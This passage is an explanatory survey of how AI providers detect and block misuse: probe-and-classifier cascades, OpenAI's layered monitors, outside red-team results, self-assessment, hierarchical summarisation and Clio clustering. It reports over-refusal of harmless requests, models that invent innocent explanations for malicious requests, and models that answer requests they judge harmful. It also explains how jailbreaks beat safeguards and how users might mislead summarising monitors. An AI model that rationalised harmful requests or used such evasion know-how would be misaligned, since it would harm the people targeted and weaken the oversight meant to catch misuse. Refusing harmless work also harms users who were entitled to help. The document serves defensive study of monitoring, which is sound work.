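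In a harmful exchange with three positions, the smoothed scores might be −4, −4 and +3, because the opening looks harmless and the danger comes at the end. If all positions counted equally, the average penalty would be about 2.7, nearly all of it for the two correct judgements about the opening. Softmax weighting gives the last position 99.8% of the weight and reduces the penalty to about 0.06, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless.

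If the exchange were harmless, the same weights would make the penalty large, about 3, because nearly all the weight would fall on the one confident mistake. This matches the deployed system, where one high score is enough to stop an answer.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and together they worked best and outperformed the 2025 method. A probe that read all of the model's layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. The best probe outperformed the smaller external classifier from the cascade and nearly matched the larger one.

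Two limitations matter for deployment. The team cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, but Kramár and colleagues found linear probes unreliable on inputs of close to a million tokens. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. These false positives would be a serious fault in a classifier that blocks requests, but in a first stage they mostly add computation.

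### Two scores, one decision

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe follows every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives +2 and the system blocks any combined score above zero. If the external classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If it gives −1, the combined score is +0.65 and the system blocks the answer, even though the external classifier alone would have let it through. Combining the scores this way blocks fewer answers than blocking when either classifier flags one, but more than requiring both to flag it.

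The decision still takes the probe's score into account because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. The team chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

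Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output, but its post includes no measurements of this. The lower correlation is better evidence for using both kinds of check.

### What the savings are measured against

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The table gives computing cost relative to the older pair of classifiers.

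| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

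The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older pair of classifiers and eightfold relative to the first cascade. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Part of that difference is presumably because the 2025 figure was for a Sonnet model, and Opus models take more computing to run.

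The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without affecting the answers. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 system added to refusals, a drop of 87%. The drop is only about a third compared with the older pair of classifiers in the table. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, but the team accepted the extra refusals in exchange for much less computation and, it appears, better protection. At this rate, 10 million queries would lead to 5,000 refusals, most of them presumably to harmless requests.

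Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the test before the first cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Even if the final system were only as robust as the older pair of classifiers, chance would produce a result this good about 15% of the time.

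Faults in the surrounding software, like the one in the 2025 tests, can also defeat all the layers at once, because a classifier only helps if the software acts on its output.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage cascade for an agent that could browse the web and run code. A fast classifier first checked whether a text was about biology. If it was, a reasoning model placed it in a taxonomy of biological threats and determined whether the user could see it. The taxonomy distinguishes weaponisation and high-risk dual-use work from general scientific explanation. The system checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output.

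Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an intention, so a small model can do it well. But the first tier then escalates everything on the topic, including ordinary biology homework, which leaves more work for the expensive second tier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes sometimes running the company's reasoning model while the answer is being generated, so that the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if the model judges the content unsafe.

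On texts resembling real traffic, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a much harder set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The two recalls shouldn't be multiplied to estimate the recall of the combined system, because they come from different test sets and the first measures how well the classifier detects any text about biology, harmful or not.

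The agent's own training was another layer. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong forum post, describes the training and the monitor as moderately robust based on these figures, but warns that sophisticated users may get past them more often than the test sets suggest.

By July 2026 the design had more layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read their activations in higher-risk uses. If these classifiers detect that a harmful answer may be coming, the text on the user's screen pauses while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. The two-tier system now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Its first tier runs several topic classifiers in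 parallel, and a flag from any of them triggers escalation. OpenAI thus uses parallel checks where a false alarm only uses up computing time, and a cascade before the decision to block.

The card reports recall on a deliberately difficult test set, separately for prompts and generated answers. It does not define "overall" recall, which presumably counts cases caught at either point. The last column shows what overall recall would be if the two checks missed cases independently.

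| | Prompt | Answer | Overall | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

On that reading, the system misses about four times as many cases as independence would predict. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt adds less than one percentage point to the catch rate from checking the answer alone, which would be unsurprising if the same monitor judges both. These results are a reason not to multiply error rates from separate tests, since doing so would make almost any stack of safeguards look close to perfect.

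OpenAI kept the two tiers for its next flagship model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to handle dangerous biology requests safely and trains its classifiers in a separate process, so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same request.

### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 give some idea of how much the outer layers add. The best universal jailbreak found in a search that used over 700,000 GPU-hours let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when nothing blocked its answers. The model solved 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI worked on the weaknesses. That last result covers only this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

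Outside testers have repeatedly found weaknesses in layered safeguards. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards over four rounds of testing. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent until OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker past some layers but not all. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

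According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which ordinary attackers cannot, so an outsider would find it harder to succeed than AISI's speed implies. Still, the need for repeated fixes suggests that the layers shared weaknesses.

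The results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were better. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without degrading the model's performance. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

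## How are conversations flagged after the answer is sent?

A blocking classifier has to decide while the user waits, and any mistake can deny someone a legitimate answer. A check that runs afterwards and can only flag conversations avoids both problems, so it can take longer, cover more kinds of harm and act on weaker evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic described such a check, called self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation it has just had.

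### Checks that only flag

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, and that it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests. If a check run after the answer is sent wrongly flags a harmless request, the user still gets the answer, and a reviewer may lose a few minutes.

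This tolerance for error allows broader coverage. In the design Anthropic described in 2025, each classifier detected one type of violation, so misuse that fitted no type could go undetected. Anthropic can justify cutting off an answer about nerve agents because its staff have defined in detail what is forbidden. Fraud is much harder to define as precisely. An offline check can start from a vaguer question, such as whether anything in the conversation looks harmful.

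Kramár and colleagues note that separate monitors that read text can add significant delay and computation. Running the monitor after the answer is sent removes the delay, though not the computation, and lets the monitor judge the complete answer.

Companies that protect websites face a similar choice. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026), a company post about a Cloudflare product, explains that when a rule blocks a web request, the evaluation stops and the customer never learns what the other rules would have found. Cloudflare now separates detection from blocking. A detection can run after the request has gone on to the website, without delaying it, if the customer has set no blocking rule for that detection.

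An offline flag also gives an attacker no feedback, whereas someone whose request is blocked knows that it failed and can try another wording. In a June 2026 blog entry, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it launched Fable 5 with some invisible safeguards because users can probe visible ones, which therefore take time to make robust (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, adding that users should know which safeguards exist and why. The apology concerned a different safeguard, but self-assessment began running the same month, and Anthropic did not introduce it publicly until October. Users can now know that the check exists, but they cannot know whether it has flagged them.

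### How self-assessment works

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the procedure. After each response, the system appends a short instruction to the conversation, such as a request to reflect on its safety. Claude replies with a compact assessment that covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may violate the usage policy
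- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it, as a priority score
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The refusal field separates harmful requests that Claude refused from those it answered. Both are evidence about the user, but an answered request also shows that the model's training failed, and perhaps a blocking classifier too. According to Business Today, users do not see the assessment, which goes to further safety monitoring and offline review.

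Self-assessment needs little computing because it reuses work the model has already done. For each token, every layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. When Claude finishes its answer, the cache already covers the conversation, so Claude has to process only the instruction to assess the conversation and then write the assessment.

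A separate classifier cannot use that cache because its layers compute different numbers, so it has to process the whole conversation itself. Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work on models that monitor their own behaviour, including a 2025 proposal from the safety organisation Redwood Research for monitors that reuse the cache.

*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo that credits India Today, gives Anthropic's figures of about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing. These figures are consistent, since ten tokens would add about 1.7% to a 600-token answer, the average length in Sharma and colleagues' sample. Ten tokens are too few for a one-sentence explanation, so the figure presumably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing and reports only that.

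The newspaper and a report by the Indian news outlet ABP Live both compare the 2% with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That comparison is out of date because the 24% is for the 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic puts the compute overhead of the probe-based cascade that followed them at roughly 1%. Self-assessment therefore probably uses at least as much compute as Anthropic's current blocking system. Its advantage is that a full-sized model judges every conversation it has, for any kind of harm.

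Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve with each new model, because the model that had the conversation is the one that judges it. With a separate classifier, assessments improve only when someone trains or installs a better one. Business Today reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every model released since Fable 5. Those models differ in ability and each judges its own conversations, so results from Fable 5 may not hold for a weaker model.

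### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general model given written instructions for the task rather than trained specifically for it. Business Today says the one in this test uses more resources, which explains why Anthropic would want a substitute.

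The 78% is the share of a stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment also flags. Prothom Alo and ABP Live both misreport it as the share of harmful conversations that the system catches. The stronger classifier makes mistakes too. Suppose it flags 1,000 conversations, of which 700 are truly harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000. If the 220 it passes over are all false alarms, it has caught all 700 harmful ones; if they are all harmful, it has caught only 480. It may also have caught any number of the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

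The same problem affects the false-positive rate. If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed, a test that treats the stronger classifier's labels as correct counts the flag as a false alarm. If both models overlook the same kind of misuse, the test does not count it as a miss. Measuring how often these errors occur would require people to read a large random sample of conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

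A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is about twenty times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused in its trial. It is high even for review, because misuse is so rare that false flags would far outnumber correct ones. Reviewers therefore depend on the priority score to decide what to read first, so the 94% matters more to them than the 78%.

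Independent evidence also suggests that general models are good at this kind of broad judgement. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a LessWrong post, presents a benchmark with 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreaks. Simply asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised commercial products. Some of those products caught almost nothing when a harmful question was asked plainly or the jailbreak was new.

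Sharma and colleagues found that trained classifiers beat a larger prompted model, but their classifiers covered only chemical weapons and had training examples written for that purpose. A general model can still be better in fields for which nobody has trained a classifier, so the two findings can both be true.

Anthropic tested this kind of generalisation by leaving examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment still detected 90% of such cases. This implies that Anthropic trains Claude to write the assessments and does not rely on the instruction alone. The result is encouraging, but the newspaper gives no false-positive rate for this test, and a model that flagged nearly everything could also reach 90%. Claude has also read about fraud and hacking in its general training, so a new form of misuse could be harder to recognise.

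### What the flags have revealed

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In the most serious case in the press reports, from August 2026, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 instances related to child sexual abuse, all linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

A customer can be a business with many users of its own, so the number of people involved could be anywhere from one to thousands. The two newspaper reports also don't say how many requests Claude refused, so it is unclear how many were only attempts and how many may have produced abusive material. The case is still good evidence for running a broad check on most traffic. It also shows the drawback of not blocking, since more than 100,000 instances accumulated and self-assessment could not have stopped any of them by itself.

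Each assessment covers only one conversation, so the link to one customer came from counting flags. Counting flags works only when individual conversations look harmful, so it would not expose the click farm described earlier.

The flags have also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, according to Zhang and colleagues. When self-assessment flags a conversation that a specialised classifier missed, that conversation could be used to retrain the classifier, provided a reviewer or a stronger model confirms the harm. This would be especially useful for rare harms. Cloudflare similarly recommends that its customers run the detections first, see what they catch in real traffic, and only then write blocking rules.

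### Can a deceived model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if an attacker has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, the same model then has to decide whether the conversation was harmful, with the attacker's story still in its input. He grants that small moderation models often misunderstand context, but they are separate from the model that the attacker persuaded. O'Shei, who teaches app development, expects companies to use both kinds of check.

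An external classifier is only partly separate from Claude, because it also has to read the attacker's text. But it has different weights and has not just written an answer that treats the request as acceptable, so an attack that works on Claude will not necessarily work on the classifier.

Research on other models gives the objection some support. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, reproduces the abstract of a paper on several open-weight reasoning models. After harmless training in mathematics or programming, these models sometimes invented innocent explanations for malicious requests and then appeared to perceive the requests as less harmful. If the same model later reviewed such a conversation, the record would include the explanation it had invented. According to the paper, a small amount of safety training prevented the problem, so the result may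 not apply to Claude.

But a model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. In the benchmark from *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a model about safety after it has answered could therefore reveal a judgement that did not affect the answer. These results are weaker evidence about a model that an attacker has misled, because such a model may get both the answer and the assessment wrong.

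Anthropic relies on other safeguards for these cases. Zhang and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and present it as one layer among several. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the assessment may miss harm, especially when users deliberately try to evade it. ABP Live reports that separate blocking systems remain in place.

Prothom Alo gives results from Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests that suggest how large the gap is:

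| Safeguard | Attackers who succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Self-assessment alone | 54% |
| Separate blocking safeguard | 25% |

Self-assessment cut the attack success rate by about a third, and the blocking safeguard cut it by about two thirds. Since a check that only flags cannot make an attack fail, the test presumably counted an attack as unsuccessful if self-assessment flagged it. If so, more than half of the attackers got what they wanted without being noticed. This result is much worse than the 78% agreement on ordinary traffic, although the two numbers measure different things. Most people who misuse a chatbot probably make little effort to deceive a monitor they cannot see, and self-assessment is better suited to finding them than to catching a skilled attacker.

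## How does hierarchical summarisation work?

Hierarchical summarisation can describe what a user has been doing across hundreds of conversations, which self-assessment cannot do because it judges each conversation separately. A model first summarises every interaction, and then a model reads many of those summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern. Anthropic developed the method for the launch of Claude's computer-use tool in October 2024.

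Before that launch, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company prepared new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. It also built classifiers for other harms it expected, such as the automated creation of social media accounts. But staff could not predict everything people would try.

Classifiers could not fill this gap, because their scores don't capture patterns such as those of a click farm, and they tend to find only harms that someone has already defined. Sumers and colleagues add that having staff read unflagged traffic to look for new harms would be impractical and could intrude on users' privacy.

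### From single interactions to a report on one user

The first stage summarises one request and the model's response. With computer use, these can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens because the input mixes text with screenshots. The summarising model compresses them into a few hundred tokens of text. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, the real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. The outcome matters because an agent that posts an advertisement on a hundred websites does more harm than one that only drafts it.

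In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user. It sorts the user's activity into types, analyses the potential harms, and cites representative interactions for each pattern so that a reviewer can check its conclusions against the originals.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the second stage reads the summaries from the first stage instead of the full interactions. At 300 tokens each, 500 summaries total 150,000 tokens and fit in one window. The original interactions would total 50 million tokens if they averaged 100,000 each. Summaries from a very large account, with 50,000 interactions, would still fill 100 such windows, so a provider would have to sample the traffic or add a third level of summaries.

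To help staff choose which of thousands of reports to review first, Anthropic describes several harm tiers in the summarising prompt, with specific examples of behaviour for each. The model assigns a tier as it writes, either to a single interaction, as an ordinary classifier would, or to a user's whole pattern of activity.

To catch misuse that nobody predicted, the prompt also tells the model to flag plainly harmful activity that the written list does not precisely describe.

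### How accurate are the summaries?

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, some from internal red-teaming and some from real use. They answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete. For accuracy, 96% of the summaries scored "Mostly" or better, which the team considered good enough for judging harm. For completeness, the figure was 98%.

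If these rates held for a typical user, about 20 of the 500 summaries behind a report would contain a serious inaccuracy and about 10 a serious omission. A click farm would still be obvious from the other summaries, but if only one interaction in 500 is harmful, omitting it from its summary removes the only evidence. The ratings are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Newer models probably summarise better, but they carry out longer and more complicated tasks.

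Usage-level reports are harder to check because they contain inferences about a whole body of activity. To confirm that a user is mainly testing websites, a rater would have to read hundreds of interactions. The team instead checked the reports during reviews. The interactions a report cited showed whether its accusation had a basis. Reviewers also opened a random sample, which helped show whether the cited interactions were typical.

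Sumers and colleagues found the reports to be "highly reliable indicators" of how people were using the tool. They measured the precision and recall of the usage-level harm tiers against the reviewers' judgements and revised the prompt to improve both, but they give no figures.

The recall measured this way is probably too high. Reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report suggested a problem, so if a report described a fraudster as an ordinary marketer, the reviewer had no reason to disagree and the mistake would not count as a miss. Precision is more trustworthy because reviewers read the evidence behind each accusation. As with self-assessment, a fair test of recall would need a random sample of the original traffic.

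### What the monitoring found

The summaries revealed attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the written list of harms did not cover. This is the best evidence that the open-ended instruction works. But Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour they saw was a limited amount of advertisement spam on online marketplaces. The attempts to buy explosives materials are clearly worse than spam, so they presumably came from red-teamers. Explosives are also an easier test than a new kind of financial fraud would be, because any large language model has learned from its general training that explosives are dangerous.

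Claude regularly refused requests that broke the usage policy, and the team concluded that the existing safeguards were largely effective. That conclusion depends partly on the same monitoring, so misuse that the summaries missed could not have changed it. It also covers the first few months of a tool that was still unreliable. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 17% of the harmful tasks it was given to carry out through a graphical interface, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 54%.

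Tian and colleagues also tested hierarchical summarisation independently. They ran agents on 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor, in a sealed environment where the agents typed commands into a terminal. Another language model monitored each run. Monitors that judged the agent's actions step by step typically detected 65% to 85% of the malicious tasks. Individual steps were often ambiguous. In one run, an agent secretly copied someone's photographs in preparation for stealing them, and a monitor that saw only the commands judged it harmless.

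Summarising the steps and then judging the summary improved detection by up to 13%. The method helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the 13% means percentage points, the largest gain is about seven tasks out of 52. Tian and colleagues still consider such monitoring unreliable.

Their measure ignores false alarms, and the test covers only single runs, most of which ended within ten steps. The result therefore supports the idea that a model judges a series of actions better from summaries, but does not show whether a model can find a pattern in hundreds of interactions from one user.

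In early 2025 Anthropic was extending the method to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that specialists could review how people used Claude in these fields and refine their ideas about the threats. The blogger Vaudano notes that an Anthropic post about misuse, including using AI to write malware, cites research on hierarchical summarisation and Clio, a system that looks for patterns across many users.

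### Clio: grouping conversations across users

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations from a large sample, regardless of who wrote them. This can reveal that fifty accounts are making the same request, which a report on one user cannot show. Anthropic built the system to study how people use Claude and to find misuse that its staff had not thought to look for.

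Clio first records several "facets" of each conversation. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants overall. Each answer is at most two sentences long. The model can also score how concerning the conversation is, from 1 to 5.

Another small model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into k clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats these two steps to reduce

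Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖², summed over all conversations i,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and mᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The number of clusters depends on the size of the sample and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would indicate how much coordinated activity could go on without forming a cluster of its own.

To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that the name describes the cluster and also distinguishes it from its neighbours. Claude then groups the clusters into broader ones. With L levels, the number of clusters shrinks from each level to the next by the factor

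(n_top ÷ n_base)^(1/(L − 1)).

For example, with three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio of each level's size to the one below is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. An analyst can start with a broad category such as writing, open smaller clusters within it, and colour them by the share of requests that Claude refused.

### Privacy rules for research and for enforcement

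For research, Anthropic wants analysts to see patterns without learning anything about individuals. It instructs the model to leave names and other identifying details out of the conversation summaries, and private information out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

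Tamkin and colleagues tested these measures on 5,000 conversations, again using a model as the judge. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the judge found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, some with fictional private details added, the judge was right 98% of the time.

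These rules would hinder an investigation. If three accounts were running a fraud together, the size threshold could remove their cluster before anyone saw it. Anthropic therefore drops the size thresholds and the final audit in safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. When it uses Clio for research or to analyse overall use, Anthropic promises anonymised and aggregated output in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The privacy results apply to research and usage analysis, not to enforcement.

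Hierarchical summarisation never had this layer of anonymity. Only the Safeguards team uses it, and Anthropic restricts access to the summaries in the same way as access to the original conversations.

### What Clio got right and what it found

The Clio team checked each step by hand and then ran the whole system on invented conversations whose topics they knew.

| Share correct | Ordinary conversations | Potentially harmful conversations |
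|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster names | 99% | 96% |
| Names of broader clusters | 95% | 99% |
| Invented conversations placed in the right category | 94% | 84% |

The first row comes from 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The difference between 93% and 98% could be due to chance. The most common fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful ones, which is the right priority for monitoring.

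The last row comes from about 39,000 invented conversations in 15 languages. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower figure for harmful topics partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing about them, which also made the test data worse, and partly to overlap between categories. Both figures overstate how well Clio would do in an investigation, because the team gave it the correct list of categories and it only had to sort its own clusters into them. Each category also averaged roughly a thousand conversations, far more than abuse by a handful of accounts would produce.

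In real traffic, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the usage policy on its own, but an investigation showed that someone was coordinating the accounts, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster consisted of sexually explicit role-play that many accounts had started with the same complicated prompt structure. Anthropic says it removed these accounts for the coordination and would not usually ban someone for a single explicit conversation. In a third case, the traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

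Clio compares meanings, so it grouped these conversations even though their wording varied. A search for identical text would have missed some of this abuse. But similar meanings do not prove coordination, since thousands of students ask for help with the same essay. Authorised staff at Anthropic therefore examine a suspicious cluster, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's output alone.

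Anthropic also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations related to American politics, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibited.

Clio can also expose gaps in other safety checks. Tamkin and colleagues compared its concern scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. The scores and flags generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

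Clio works by finding many similar conversations, so the team does not consider it useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. Using hierarchical summarisation to report on one user at least gives the model a chance to detect such a case.

### Lost details and misleading text

A summary that works well for grouping may lack details a reviewer needs as evidence. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that prompts a model for about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why. The prompt tells the model to leave out details of the particular program, so that the same action in two different programs gets nearly the same summary. This makes unusual behaviour easier to find, but a reviewer would have to return to the original to learn which file the agent changed. Clio's standard prompt also forbids all proper nouns, so a summary would omit the name of a person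 whom several users were harassing.

The summaries in Anthropic's per-user monitoring are longer, and they don't have to hide names from the Safeguards staff who read them. But the first-stage model receives only one interaction at a time, so it has to select details without access to the others. A company's name may seem trivial in one request and matter only because nine other requests mention the same company. If the first summary omits the name, the second stage cannot recover it, and experiments with compressed histories have found that such losses matter.

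Summaries also need to record whether the request succeeded. The *Hodoscope* prompt requires the model to describe failed actions as failures. Without this information, a user whose requests Claude refused a hundred times would look the same as one it helped a hundred times. Pramod and colleagues found that the monitors in their benchmark flagged refusals as misuse, so a model may not make the distinction unprompted.

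A user who suspects monitoring may also write text intended to mislead the summarising model, which is why Anthropic does not publish the exact prompt. The second-stage model has some protection because it reads only what the first model passed on, never the user's own words. A reviewer who opens the cited interactions can correct a summary that makes an innocent user look guilty, but when a summary makes a guilty user look innocent, the report is ranked last and probably nobody reads the original. Anthropic uses the summaries alongside classifiers that read the original text, so a user would have to mislead both.

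### Cost and delay

Nearly all the cost comes from the first step, reading the original conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81 at the prices Anthropic charged customers, including $45 for that step.

Computer use is much more expensive to summarise. At the same prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about 30 cents to summarise a 100,000-token interaction, or about $150 for 500. Reading the 500 summaries in the second stage would add only 45 cents. With the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku, the first stage would cost about $13, though Anthropic's accuracy figures would not apply to Haiku's summaries. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the proportions should be similar.

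Agents increase the cost further because each new request to the model usually repeats the whole history of the task. Tian and colleagues found that, because of this repetition, about 95% of the tokens their agents used were input. If a task has ten steps and each adds one unit of text, summarising every exchange in full means reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, although the task contains only 10. A provider can avoid most of this repetition by reading only the last exchange of each session, which includes the earlier ones. Clio does this in one of its sampling methods.

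The method is also slow to respond, since a user has to do something repeatedly before it can appear in a report as a pattern. Anthropic uses its offline monitors to estimate how often jailbreaks get past the blocking classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless requests, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A delay does little harm to these estimates, but it matters when someone is currently misusing the model.

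More frequent reports would reduce the delay but not eliminate it. Even the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on agents' actions often flagged misuse at the wrong time. When a harmful task consisted of harmless-looking parts, only 33–50% of harmful runs were first flagged after the agent had committed to the harm but before it had finished. A provider needs a blocking classifier for harms that take seconds, and Sumers and colleagues use the summaries to decide where to add one.

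## How is harm detected when one user spreads it over many sessions?

A model is more likely to help with a harmful task when the parts of the task arrive in separate sessions. Isak and Dressman measured this by dividing two tasks, one in online fraud and one in weapon-making, into parts. They gave the same parts to nine models in three ways: all in one request, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session. They ran each combination of task, model and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

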